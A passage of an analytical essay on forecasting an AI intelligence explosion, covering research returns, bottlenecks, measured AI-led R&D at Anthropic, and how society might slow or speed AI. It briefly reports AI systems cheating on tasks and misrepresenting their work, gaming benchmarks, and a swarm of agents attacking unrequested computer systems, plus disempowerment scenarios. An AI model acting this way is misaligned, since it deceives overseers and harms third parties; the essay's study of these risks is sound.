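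Bloom and colleagues measured research effort by spending, which covers equipment as well as people, so r for labour alone would be lower. Their method gives an r of about a third for the American economy as a whole. The implications for AI depend on whether AI software behaves more like chips or the average industry, and Ho and Whitfill's estimates fall between the two.

### Thorstad's critique

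The philosopher David Thorstad uses the evidence on ideas as part of a broader case in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). Thorstad argues that an explosion requires growth to keep accelerating for a long time, and that defenders of this extraordinary assumption have offered nothing like the evidence it needs. Most accelerating processes soon run into some shortage. Thorstad also points out that exponential improvements in hardware have often produced only linear improvements in performance, for instance in computer chess.

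A defender of the intelligence explosion hypothesis can accept most of this, because the acceleration doesn't have to last long to matter. With Chan and colleagues' figures, progress would be ten times faster than now before software efficiency had risen 400-fold, and Genewein and colleagues estimate that algorithms already improve at least threefold a year. Thorstad is right that nobody has shown growth would continue until machines exceed people by many orders of magnitude, but even a brief acceleration might carry AI past human level.

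The point about linear gains is harder to answer. The equation describes efficiency, but superintelligence is defined by ability. If each step up in ability takes ten times as much effective compute, a thousandfold gain in efficiency yields three steps. Whether three steps are enough depends on the forecaster's definition of superintelligence. If many copies count as one system, running more of them may be enough even if each copy barely improves.

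### Slow experiments and tasks that stay human

Training a leading model can take three months or more, and nobody knows exactly how good the model is until the run ends. If every doubling of efficiency needed a full training run, doublings could come no faster than once every three months. In the r = 1.2 example above, this limit would hardly matter for the first ten doublings. With Chan and colleagues' faster figures, the limit would apply from the third doubling, and progress would then be steady rather than explosive.

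Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms also make training runs and experiments more efficient, so the waiting time could shrink as research speeds up. Developers can also keep improving a model after its main training run. So far they have mostly used greater efficiency to train larger models, and runs have stayed long. A company that prioritized speed could choose shorter runs, but Chan and colleagues find no direct evidence on how much runs could be shortened.

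Tasks that AI can't do cause a similar delay. OpenAI's GPT-6, for example, still fails some debugging problems that experienced researchers at the company can solve in hours or days. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) includes such tasks in a model where each part of research depends on the others. Greater efficiency supplies more labour for the tasks AI can already do, but only greater capability reduces the share that people still have to do. A developer that made today's models a million times cheaper would therefore soon be waiting for its human staff. The paper's model leaves out shortages of compute for experiments, which would slow progress further.

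### Who checks the work?

The growth equation assumes that researchers can tell an improvement from a mistake. Suppose one in ten of the changes AI researchers propose helps, and the company's checks pass 90% of the good changes but also 10% of the bad ones. Half of the changes that pass will then be good. If only one proposal in a hundred helps, as might happen once the easy improvements are gone, 8% of those that pass will be good. Running more AI researchers produces more good and bad proposals but doesn't raise the share of passing changes that are good.

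Better checks would help, but they get harder to design as the work moves beyond what people understand. AI systems sometimes cheat on tasks and misrepresent what they have done, and Chan and colleagues consider reliable oversight by other AI systems an unsolved problem. Evaluators already have trouble, and Kinniment and colleagues describe abilities relevant to AI research as "getting harder to measure" in the title of their November update.

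The strongest reply is that AI research often has an objective test. Someone can check whether a new method trains equally good models with half the compute by training the models and comparing them, without understanding why the method works. This approach works well for efficiency but less well for capability, because planning and judgement have no such test, and a model trained to raise a benchmark score may get better only at the benchmark. The evaluation problem is therefore more likely to make AI's self-improvement uneven than to stop it. Software could become more efficient and better at whatever computers can grade, while progress in judgement depended on slow human review.

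At Anthropic, human code review has already become the bottleneck as Claude writes more of the code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

### How much AI research AI already does

Anthropic has published the most direct measure of automation. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed tracking how much AI research AI performs, how well people oversee it, and where the compute goes. Using ratings from its own models, the company estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, a figure that Campbell (2026) also reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. Chan and colleagues describe the 26% as work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision, and put the share in March at 1%.

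The share of work led by AI rose from 1% to 26% in five months, but this does not measure how much faster the work gets done. If AI did 26% of a fixed amount of work instantly and the rest took as long as before, the work would be finished 1.35 times as fast. The effect could be much larger, because AI also helps people with the tasks they lead. It could be smaller if AI mostly does extra work. For example, if a laboratory with 100 projects added 35 minor ones that nobody would otherwise have done, all led by AI, the AI-led share would be 26%, but the original 100 projects would finish no sooner.

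The share also provides no evidence about r. Even if AI did all the research at a company, returns could be so poor that progress slowed.

Counts of code have the same weakness. AI's share of approved code at Anthropic rose from a few percent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026, and in the second quarter of 2026 contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, agrees that this does not mean they did eight times as much research. But Kwa calculates that if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, coding agents alone must have more than doubled researchers' effective output. Others at METR disagree, and the conclusion depends mostly on the assumption about quality.

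Staff surveys are even less reliable. When Anthropic cited a survey of its employees in an earlier risk report, METR (2026) objected to the small sample and to the coarseness and framing of the questions. People also judge their own speed poorly. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed the tools had made them about 20% faster.

### Has progress itself sped up?

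A better test is whether models are improving faster than they used to. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026 investigating this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot verify part of the conclusion.

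The evidence METR could publish is an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores for Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that other analyses of the benchmarks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributes about 80% of it to AI.

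If overall progress has doubled, researchers must have sped up by much more. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) supposes that half of past progress came from better software and half from more training compute. For the total to double while compute grows as before, software has to improve three times as fast. If labour and experiment compute matter equally and σ is 1, tripling that rate takes nine times the labour. Cotra raises this slightly because ideas have since become harder to find, and arrives at a very uncertain estimate of a tenfold speed-up for each researcher.

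Other estimates of how much researcher productivity must rise to double overall AI progress differ widely. Anthropic earlier estimated about 40-fold, roughly ten times the fourfold gain it then observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimates about fivefold, and gives about eightfold as its interpretation of the AI Futures Model. So two people who agree on how much faster researchers work can disagree about whether AI progress has doubled or barely changed.

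METR's result also bears on the compute bottleneck. With equal weights and an elasticity of 0.5, no amount of labour can more than double research output. Under Cotra's half-and-half assumption, METR's central figures imply that AI's contribution alone has made software progress about 2.6 times as fast. If so, the bottleneck can't be that tight. But a bottleneck that tight would be compatible with the lower figure of 1.4 for all companies, or with Anthropic having moved more of its compute into experiments. The result is some evidence for a looser limit, but outsiders can't check the alternatives because of the redactions.

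Progress can also speed up for reasons other than AI improving AI. Epoch AI found that its index of the best models' capabilities began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, around when models trained to reason at length arrived. People discovered that training method when AI contributed little to AI research. Another such method could produce a rise in benchmark scores that looks like AI self-improvement.

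Even if AI caused all of the recent acceleration, that wouldn't show that r is above 1. As AI takes over more of the work, research labour jumps and progress speeds up whatever the returns, as in the r = 0.7 example. Cotra observes that a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year, but this assumes that the acceleration compounds. Mowshowitz, summarising METR, reports that it saw no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. That gives some support to those who expect an explosion, but it covers only the first year of a process that might last several.

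To separate the two explanations, a forecaster would need to know whether progress keeps accelerating once the share of automated work levels off. Estimating r properly would also require figures on how companies divide spending among staff, compute for experiments, and compute for running automated researchers. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* says the available evidence depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release.

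## Checking what the forecast assumes about society

Most models of self-improving AI include researchers, chips and software, but no governments, voters or trade unions. If a country bans large training runs, or the public turns against AI, the forecaster has to change the inputs by hand. Critics think this omission is typical of the field, and that most theories of superintelligence rest on *technological determinism*, the belief that technology develops by its own logic and society mostly adapts to it.

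Whether they are right depends on how each account treats society's response. The author may exclude that response by assumption, argue that it would be too weak to change the outcome, or model it.

Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (2020) estimates when the computation needed to train a transformative model will become affordable. The estimate depends on how much computation the training takes, how fast algorithms improve and hardware gets cheaper, and how much somebody is willing to spend. Willingness to spend is a social factor, but the model has no term for a ban or public opposition. Ishizaki and Sugiyama's 2025 model, in which AI reaches a singularity through recursive self-improvement, excludes society more openly. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, quotes their acknowledgement that it assumes "no external disruptions" apart from limited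 resources.

Jan Kulveit and colleagues discuss society at length in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They describe how people could slowly lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI takes over their roles. But they expect resistance to fail, partly because AI would strengthen the security forces.

*A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025) gives society a place in the equations. Capability I and resources x (compute, data, energy and capital) change according to

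dI/dt = F(I, x, u) and dx/dt = G(I, x, u)

where u stands for policy, including limits on deployment and safety constraints. A forecaster can use this to work out what a given policy would do to growth. But u is an input, so the forecaster still has to decide which policy governments would adopt as AI improves.

| Account | Society's response | Decisive words or device |
|---|---|---|
| Chalmers, 2010 | Excluded | "absent defeaters" |
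| Müller and Bostrom's survey, 2012–13 | Excluded | No "major negative disruption" |
| Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, 2014 | Excluded | Development efforts "do not effectively cease" |
| Cotra, 2020 | Excluded, except for spending | No term for bans or opposition |
| AI Impacts survey, 2023 | Excluded | No "major negative disruption" |
| Ishizaki and Sugiyama, 2025 | Excluded | "no external disruptions" |
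| Genewein and colleagues, 2026 | Excluded from the estimates, listed as an open question | Legal and regulatory limits "beyond the scope" |
| Vinge, 1993 | Argued to be too weak | Competition defeats any ban |
| Kulveit and colleagues, 2025 | Argued to be too weak | Security forces contain a revolt |
| *AI 2027*, 2025 | Modelled in part | Governments and companies race or slow down |
| *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, 2025 | Modelled as an outside input | The policy variable u |

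The critics are right that calculations often leave out society's response, as seven of these eleven accounts do. They are less accurate about what the writers believe, because a writer can leave a factor out of an argument and still think it important. Chalmers, for example, thinks that if anything prevents superintelligence, it will most likely be that people become unwilling to continue.

Modelling society can also change a forecast less than one might expect. *AI 2027* has two endings. In one, the United States and China keep racing, and in the other, a small American oversight committee votes to slow down. Superintelligence arrives in both, and the vote mainly affects whether people stay in control of it.

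### Conditions inside the arguments

Chalmers argues that superintelligence will come "absent defeaters", an exception that is narrower than it sounds. He counts as defeaters only things that keep intelligent systems from using a capacity they have. If the term covered anything that prevents superintelligence, the argument would claim only that superintelligence will come unless something stops it. If each machine improves on its maker by less and less, the argument fails, but not because of a defeater, since the machines never had the capacity. A shortage of energy or money could count either as a defeater or as a lack of capacity.

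Situational defeaters are unfavourable circumstances, such as a world war, while motivational defeaters are a lack of willingness. As superintelligence gets closer, people may decide they don't want it, or governments may prevent it by legal, financial or military means, though Chalmers doubts that they could do so indefinitely. A machine more intelligent than any person might also conclude that building its own successor was against its interests, or its designers might have made it reluctant. A single machine that strongly wanted to build better ones could proceed despite the others' reluctance, but perhaps only if it came first, since otherwise machines of similar ability might restrain it.

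A defeater can stop progress at any of three stages: on the way to human-level AI, from human-level AI to AI more intelligent than any human, or from there to superintelligence. If each stage has a 20% chance of being stopped, the chance of getting through all three is 0.8³, or 51%, even if every premise of the argument is true. The time frame also matters. Chalmers allows centuries for the first stage, so a thirty-year ban wouldn't defeat his conclusion, but it would make most forecasts for 2035 wrong.

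The *technological completion conjecture* in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* has a similar condition. It holds that if scientific and technological development efforts "do not effectively cease", then "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology" will be obtained. People sometimes shorten this to say that whatever can be built will be built, which drops the condition and makes the claim deterministic.

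Even if its condition is met, the conjecture doesn't specify when superintelligence will arrive or which technology will produce it. It is compatible with a fifty-year pause, and with superintelligence arriving through emulation rather than larger language models. Bostrom also thought that society could influence the order in which technologies arrive, and he recommended delaying dangerous ones and speeding up those that protect against them.

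### Why forecasters leave society out

The simplest reason is that the calculation would otherwise be very hard. Forecasters have six decades of data on hardware prices and one decade on large training runs, but no comparable record of how countries behave when superintelligence seems near. Social predictions about AI have also done badly. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, published the scenario *What 2026 looks like*. According to AI as Normal Technology, a newsletter by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the scenario's technical predictions proved "eerily accurate", but Kokotajlo has conceded that the social ones were mostly wrong even in direction.

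Leaving society out also separates questions that call for different expertise. AI researchers know a lot about whether a training method is likely to work, but have no special knowledge of the chance of war between great powers. Asking them to assume that there will be no war keeps their guesses about war out of their answer to the technical question. Chalmers similarly writes that considerations internal to AI can't exclude a disaster or a ban. This division of labour is sensible as long as somebody also estimates how likely such events are.

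Some forecasts are warnings about what will happen if nobody acts, not predictions that nobody will. Kulveit and colleagues, for example, extrapolate "the natural evolution of current trends and incentives", and they would like people to change those trends. The fact that people might resist doesn't refute such a forecast, but readers still need to know how likely it is that nobody will act.

The authors' training probably matters as well. Good was a statistician, Vinge was a computer scientist, and Chalmers and Bostrom are philosophers. Fisher and Severini, who work on government at Georgetown University, say the experts political leaders consult are an overlapping group of computer scientists, technology leaders and think-tank researchers. They want expertise defined more broadly, because disagreements about AI's future often depend on beliefs about history that technical knowledge can't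 settle. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun, has attributed some of his worry about AI to being "mildly depressed".

Other authors leave society out because they have considered its response and concluded that competition would overpower it.

### Would competition defeat restraint?

Vinge argued in 1993 that progress would continue even if every government understood the threat and was "in deadly fear of it". He wrote that each advance in automation brings such large economic, military and even artistic advantages that "forbidding such things merely assures that someone else will get them first". Fisher and Severini point out that this argument, a claim about human nature rather than computers, was new to his case. Vinge still thought people had some influence over the outcome. He compared the singularity to an avalanche that a small push can start, though nobody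 may know which push is the right one.

When Chalmers discussed the subject with cadets and staff at West Point, the US military academy, they similarly agreed that their government wouldn't try to prevent superhuman AI, because a foreign power would then be more likely to build it first. Genewein and colleagues are less certain. They list a deliberate slowdown as a possible bottleneck, perhaps after an accident, a military abuse of AI or a public backlash, but add that economic pressure and international rivalry "may override" it.

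A simple game shows what the argument depends on. Suppose that two countries can each race to build superintelligence or hold back. Each values being ahead at 10 and being behind at −10, and a catastrophe would cost each of them 100. The table gives one country's expected result when the risk is low (a 5% chance of catastrophe if one country races and 8% if both do) and when it is high (15% and 20%):

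| What happens | Low risk | High risk |
|---|---|---|
| Neither country races | 0 | 0 |
| It races alone | 10 − 5 = 5 | 10 − 15 = −5 |
| It holds back while the other races | −10 − 5 = −15 | −10 − 15 = −25 |
| Both race | −8 | −20 |

When the risk is low, each country does better by racing no matter what the other does, so both race and end up worse off than if neither had. Vinge describes this situation. When the risk is high, racing is the better choice for a country only if it expects its rival to race. An agreement to hold back could then last if each side could check what the other was doing.

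Vinge's argument is therefore weakest in his own example, where governments are in deadly fear of superintelligence. Such governments have less reason to want it first, unless they think a rival's version would be much more dangerous than their own. That was roughly the reasoning at West Point. The game also treats each country as a single player. Rivalry between companies inside one country is easier to control, because their government can impose the same rules on all of them.

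When the risk is high, the outcome depends largely on what each side believes about the other. Fisher and Severini observe that belief in the coming transformation creates pressure to achieve it first. Two governments that accepted Vinge's argument would both race, and the race would seem to confirm it.

### Dafoe's version of determinism

The political scientist Allan Dafoe, one of Genewein's co-authors, gave competition a more limited role in *On Technological Determinism* (2015). Dafoe treats determinism as a family of claims, though scholars mostly use the word as an accusation. The claims differ in how far they take technology to develop beyond anyone's control and how strongly they take it to shape society. Someone can hold one kind of claim without the other. For example, the printing press may have transformed Europe even if printers and rulers could have developed it quite differently.

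Dafoe's proposed mechanism, *military–economic adaptationism*, works much like natural selection:

1. Societies try out different technologies and different ways of organising themselves around them.
2. Some of these combinations bring more wealth or military power than others.
3. Societies that adopt the powerful combinations expand, and their rivals have to copy them or lose ground.
4. Over time, the surviving societies come to resemble one another in the ways that matter for competition, whether or not their members wanted this.

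The mechanism works better under some conditions than others, and the most important condition Dafoe gives is the scale of analysis. A historian who studies one laboratory over five years finds arguments, accidents and decisions that could have gone otherwise. Across many countries and several centuries, much of their influence averages out and the effect of selection becomes visible. Determinists and their critics can therefore both be right if they are describing different scales.

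Competition also has to be strong. Under the Tokugawa shoguns, Japan tightly restricted firearms for more than two centuries, during which it faced no serious foreign threat. After American warships arrived in 1853, it adopted foreign weapons within a few decades.

Selection favours whatever brings an advantage, which gives some reason to expect that somebody will eventually build a very powerful form of AI if it is feasible. This is much weaker evidence about how they will build it, because selection can favour any mechanism that brings the advantage. It is also weak evidence about the next ten years. A handful of companies and two leading countries are too few for individual decisions to average out, so one chief executive's choice or one treaty could affect which pathway gets funded.

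### What critics find missing

Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, criticises forecasters for including only *positive feedback*, in which each change reinforces the next. In the scenarios of Kulveit and colleagues and of the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, harms from AI make one another worse until people lose control or society breaks down. These scenarios include hardly any *negative feedback*, in which a harm provokes a response that reduces it.

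New technologies have often provoked such responses. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the early 1830s. In 2023 American screenwriters won contract rules on the use of AI. Jedlička thinks today's displaced workers may organise better than earlier ones, since many are highly skilled. He can also imagine an opposing group of "AI-loyalists", whose jobs depend on the industry and who would defend its expansion.

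People also respond to what they believe about AI, which may differ from what it can do. If enough customers believe that a sound bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. Similarly, the expectation of superintelligence could set off a political upheaval before anyone builds it. Reactions to anticipated AI could become powerful enough to redirect its development, a point Jedlička calls a *social singularity*. This might prevent the technological singularity or merely come before it.

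His historical cases are better evidence that people resist new technologies than that resistance stops them. Power looms and threshing machines spread despite the revolts, and he accepts that the revolts' direct impact was often short-lived. He also gives no probabilities, and acknowledges that he hasn't turned his mechanisms into a systematic procedure for building scenarios. He mainly criticizes forecasts of what AI will do to society, so much of the criticism applies only indirectly to forecasts of how capable AI will become.

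One of his examples bears on the choice between pathways. Before the Civil War, American railways used more than twenty incompatible track gauges. The Union's victory helped make one of them the national standard, for reasons that had little to do with engineering. Someone who understood trains perfectly could have predicted that railways would spread, but not which gauge would become standard. Early decisions about AI, such as whether companies let others download and modify their models, could also commit developers to a pathway that later becomes hard to leave.

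Institutions also differ between countries. The European Union has stricter AI laws than the United States, and the Chinese state controls deployment more tightly than either. A forecast with one worldwide path assumes that these differences won't matter, perhaps because the leading country sets the pace for everyone. That assumption may be reasonable for the first superintelligence, but it is much less reasonable for AI's spread through the world economy.

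Fisher and Severini are more concerned with assumptions about history. Many forecasters treat technical progress as a long exponential trend that will continue. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, for instance, accepts that any single technology eventually levels off in an S-shaped curve, but argues that a new one always takes over, so overall progress keeps accelerating. Past successions don't prove that there will be another, or that anyone will pay for it. In the early 1900s the historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the doubling rate of coal extraction to the progress of thought, which he expected to resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

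Fisher and Severini conclude that anyone who calls the transformation inevitable takes on a heavy burden of argument. Bostrom avoided most of that burden in 2009 by making the outcome conditional on current trends continuing and superintelligence being feasible. The criticism is sound against Vinge and Kurzweil, but much weaker against a forecaster who extends a measured trend by three years and gives a probability.

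### The case for slow diffusion

Narayanan and Kapoor reject determinism for a different reason. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they compare AI to electricity and expect it to transform the economy over decades. They distinguish several stages, each with its own limit on speed: *invention* of new AI methods; *innovation*, which turns methods into products; and *adoption* and *diffusion*, in which people and organisations take up the products and reorganise around them.

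Electricity is their main precedent. For nearly forty years after Edison opened his first central power station, electric motors had little visible effect on productivity. Factory owners gained little by replacing a steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came when they rebuilt their factories around production lines, which also meant changing how they hired, trained and supervised workers.

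Safety concerns slow diffusion further. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier collected about fifty uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime. Most still relied on statistical techniques that were decades old. A newer tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly detecting cases that doctors had already diagnosed.

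Many people can also use a technology without using it for much of their work. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that Narayanan and Kapoor focus on the most cautious users, while the most aggressive ones determine how quickly AI is adopted. Hospitals may take years to approve a sepsis tool, but in one study 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT in making clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their institutions. This shows that AI use can spread despite slow institutions, but not how much doctors rely on it, so it only partly answers the point about working hours.

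A more important part of the reply is that superintelligence may not require most of the economy to adopt AI first. *AI 2027* treats AI companies as the most important adopters, followed by governments and armed forces. An AI company knows how to use its own models and faces little regulation when it does. If recursive self-improvement happens inside such a company, it doesn't depend on farms and law firms reorganising.

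The two sides also disagree about learning from the real world. Narayanan and Kapoor note that AlphaZero needed only hours of self-play, whereas self-driving cars took over two decades because developers couldn't let them learn by crashing. They expect similar limits wherever AI needs to experiment on people or organisations. The AI Futures Project replies that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so the delay reflects how much data current AI needs and might shrink as AI improves. This is a good reply about driving, but it is less convincing about drug trials or economic policy, where even a faster learner would have to wait for patients or the economy to respond.

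In their newsletter, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that this response "mostly talks past us". They don't expect self-improvement to lead to superintelligence, because better technical design can't remove external obstacles to building and deploying powerful systems. They also thought AI developers were nowhere close to recursive self-improvement. That judgement looks much less plausible now, because less than a year later Claude was leading about a quarter of Anthropic's AI research and development, by the company's own estimate. Their central thesis doesn't depend on that judgement, though, because they argue that effects on society will be gradual even if capabilities advance quickly. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* likewise places the speed limits between a new capability and its economic impact.

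The slow-diffusion argument is thus mostly about what happens after a capability exists, but it still affects some pathways to superintelligence. Scaling requires investors to keep raising their spending on hardware, which they won't do unless customers pay for AI. If businesses take decades to reorganise around AI, revenue may fall short and scaling may slow. Slow diffusion could also hold back the chip-production loop, which needs factories, power plants and permits. It would affect software self-improvement much less, provided that a company already has enough chips. A forecaster who accepts Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence should therefore lower the weight on scaling more than on software self-improvement.

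### How forecasts lose their conditions

A *conditional forecast* applies only if a stated condition holds. People can easily leave out the condition when they repeat the forecast, because a headline usually has room for only the date.

Müller and Bostrom's survey and the 2023 AI Impacts survey both told respondents to "assume that human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". Müller and Bostrom's abstract omits this condition when it reports an even chance of high-level machine intelligence by about 2040 to 2050. The AI Impacts abstract keeps it, introducing the 2047 date with "If science continues undisrupted", but many people who quote that date leave the condition out.

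The clause is also ambiguous. A world war clearly counts as a major negative disruption, but a treaty against training larger models might not, since most scientific work would continue and a respondent who approved of the treaty might not call it negative. Two researchers with the same beliefs could therefore give different dates if only one of them set aside the possibility of regulation.

The missing condition matters most when progress in AI itself provokes the disruption. Imagine 100 equally likely futures. In 60 of them, AI would reach human level by 2047 if nobody interfered. In half of those 60, its approach alarms governments, which impose a ban that lasts past 2047. In the other 40 futures AI develops more slowly and nobody bans it. A forecaster could then give three different figures:

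- If nobody interfered in any of the futures, AI would reach human level in 60 out of 100.
- Among the 70 futures that have no ban, AI reaches human level in 30, or 43%.
- Among all 100 futures, bans included, AI reaches human level in 30.

Respondents who read the surveys' wording in the most natural way would give the first figure, 60%. A journalist who reports it as the chance of human-level AI by 2047 has doubled the true figure of 30%, even though every respondent answered correctly. To avoid this error, a forecaster has to estimate how likely a disruption is and whether it becomes more likely as AI improves.

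Results from growth models need the same care. Chan and colleagues' estimate of a tenfold acceleration within about 17 months of full automation assumes that nobody intervenes in that time. But the company's rivals, its government and the public would then have more reason to intervene than ever before.

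## Adding society's response to the forecast

No record exists of how countries behave when superintelligence looks close, so the nearest substitute is the history of technologies that people held back even though someone stood to gain from them.

### Technologies that people held back

AI Impacts, which ran the 2023 survey of AI researchers, has also collected such cases. *Incentivized technologies not pursued* includes only technologies that offered someone a large reward, which they gave up because of ethical concerns or harm to others.

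Nuclear power is the best documented case. According to AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), American reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s and cost nine times as much. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission kept adding safety rules, sometimes during construction. The United States never banned new reactors, but the only ones begun since 1978 that it has completed are two units at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987, after the Chernobyl disaster, and Italy closed its four plants by 1990. Germany chose to close its plants after the Fukushima accident of 2011. Closing half of them added about $3.4 billion a year in running costs and climate damage and caused 1,100 early deaths a year from air pollution, for a benefit of about $0.2 billion. France had the same information but gets 70% of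 its electricity from nuclear power.

Builders normally learn to make a technology more cheaply by making more of it. Once rules and protests had cut the number of new nuclear reactors, builders stopped learning and costs stayed high, which gave people even less reason to build. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* describes a similar circle in geoengineering, which would cool the planet by, for example, spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. It might cost $1–10 billion a year and save $1–10 trillion. Opponents object that nobody has shown it to be safe, and their opposition stops researchers from finding out whether it is. A small scientific community maintained this taboo on research. The editor of a major climate journal did a lot to weaken the taboo by breaking it, and the number of papers on the subject rose more than twentyfold in the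 next two years.

In human challenge trials, doctors deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. Such trials might have brought covid vaccines forward by more than a month, but nobody ran one until several vaccines had been approved through the usual trials. Regulators get blamed if something they approve goes wrong, and get little credit if it goes well.

Human cloning is the case people mention most often, but it is less useful for forecasting because countries gave up little by banning it. After Scottish scientists announced the cloning of Dolly the sheep in 1997, many countries banned the cloning of people, and nobody has credibly reported a cloned baby since. Few people wanted one, though, the procedure would have been dangerous for the child, and no company or army would have gained much from it.

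These cases show that people can hold back a valuable technology for decades, but not how often this happens, because AI Impacts searched for examples of restraint.

### How closely AI resembles these cases

The most important difference is who gets the reward. Much of the benefit of nuclear power is cleaner air, which no company can sell. AI Impacts considers this the biggest reason to doubt that its cases show people resisting a strong temptation. AI companies can sell what they make, and investors pay heavily for a stake in them. Anthropic raised $81 billion in its stock market debut in November 2026.

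Enforcement is also harder for AI than for nuclear power. A reactor under construction is easy to see, but a data centre training an AI model looks much like one updating a search engine. Nuclear restraint could also help even if only some countries practised it, because the danger grows roughly in proportion to the number of power plants. If a single AI system could endanger the whole world, Italy's refusal to build one would achieve little if France went ahead.

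Other differences favour restraint. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* argues that preventing an innovation is much easier than preventing the spread of an existing technology. Nobody yet has the design for a superintelligence, so a ban would not have to take it away from anyone. The same essay points out that Russia and China relaxed some rules during the pandemic and approved covid vaccines before the West, but that theirs were less effective because the best medical research was still in Western countries. So a cautious leader doesn't automatically lose to a less cautious rival, though the lead in AI is short.

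Nuclear power also suggests that limits on *using* a technology slow its development. This may apply only partly to AI, because a company can keep improving a model without releasing it.

### What people did in 2026

In July 2026 more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Reece (2026) quotes their view that society "may need the option to buy time". AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* reports that they wanted government support for an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development. They had not yet asked anyone to use such tools. According to *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Anthropic endorsed the letter and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it.

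In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and called for a slower pace, because AI had begun to speed up AI research and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei thought "even an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk. Parekh (2026), in *‘All Together Now’ in AI*, reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had publicly agreed by that evening, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang had dissented two days earlier.

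*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out five principles for legislation in November. Companies would have to assess risks, submit to outside testing and give independent evaluators roughly the same access as employees. They would also have to wait, at first for perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to improve the next one. The government could block training or deployment when safety had not kept up with capability. Amodei still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

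Anthropic also postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Amodei called the delay substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. OpenAI had already dropped the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after poor results in alignment tests, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so customers waited only weeks for a replacement.

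Governments have acted less consistently. Parekh writes that in June the US government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days and then restricted OpenAI's. The White House has since set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that legislation has largely stalled. That may change when the Democrats take control of Congress in January, though President Trump has dismissed calls for regulation. Individual states could also act, and fifty legislatures offer more chances of a restriction than Congress alone. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports Amodei's position that a federal law should leave states free to pass stricter ones.

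Voters have been the most decisive. In November they sided against data centres in nearly all of 41 local ballot measures, Political Wire reported in *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Opponents mostly object to electricity bills, water use and pollution, so these votes are weak evidence of opposition to superintelligence itself. A local refusal may also just move a data centre to another county. But the American movement against nuclear power also began with local campaigns, such as the one that defeated a plant at Bodega Bay in California in the early 1960s, and these grew into national organisations.

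### Pressure to go faster

A forecast that includes only the ways society slows AI development will predict progress that is too slow, because governments have often funded faster technological development. Jedlička traces the internet to American defence research, and the technology boom of the 1990s and 2000s partly to research spending and tax relief. He describes a similar alliance of companies, investors and defence agencies behind AI today, and says China's government is putting vast resources into its own programme.

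Even modest support can outweigh the measures taken so far. At the growth rates Genewein and colleagues use, effective compute rises by about 32% in six weeks. If subsidies raised annual growth in hardware spending from 2.5-fold to threefold, the extra spending would make up that amount in about 18 months, even if everyone had stopped all work for the six weeks. Investors don't seem worried by the delay. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced it.

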